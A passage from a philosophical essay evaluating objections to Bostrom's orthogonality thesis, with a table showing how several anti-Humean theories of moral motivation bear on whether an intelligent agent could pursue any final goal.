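Bostrom adds that his reply about alien minds would succeed if someone could build such a system to pursue *any given final goal*. But this condition is more or less the orthogonality thesis for alien minds, so if we already had reason to accept it, we wouldn't need the reply. Without it, we know only that one objection might not apply. This makes the reply about alien minds the weakest of his three. The reply about acquisition is the strongest, because it doesn't require the agent to have an unusual mind or to give moral beliefs a small role.

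### What each anti-Humean theory implies

Anti-Humean theories describe how an agent is motivated once it has the relevant beliefs. None of them implies that an agent skilled at prediction and planning will acquire those beliefs, so anyone who accepts the motivating-belief objection has to defend that premise separately. If the premise is false, the orthogonality thesis still holds, whichever theory of motivation is true.

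The table therefore assumes that the premise is true, and that every highly intelligent agent will come to believe that suffering is bad. The thesis "fails" if no agent with that belief could make counting sand its main goal. It "narrows" if such an agent could care most about counting sand, but not only about that. It "stands" if such an agent could care about nothing else. The table presents Plato's theory as J. L. Mackie described it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

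| Theory | Does the belief motivate by itself? | Does that motivation prevail? | Orthogonality thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato: knowing the Good is enough to make anyone pursue it | Yes, in everyone who has the knowledge | Yes | Fails, if the agent's belief amounts to such knowledge |
| McDowell: a virtuous person's way of seeing a situation moves her | Only as part of that way of seeing | Yes, in a fully virtuous person | Stands, unless intelligence also brings virtue |
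| Besires: every moral belief is also a desire | Yes, in everyone | Not always | Narrows |
| Nagel: recognising a reason can produce a new desire | Yes, in those who respond properly to reasons | Not always | Stands, or narrows if good planners must respond to moral reasons |
| Dancy and Shafer-Landau: a belief can be enough, but other conditions can stop it | Yes, when nothing stops it | Not always | Stands, if an agent's constitution could permanently stop it |
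| Scanlon: rational people normally intend what they judge they have conclusive reason to do | Yes, in rational people who judge that they have such a reason | Normally, in rational people | Stands, if an agent can plan well without being rational in this sense |
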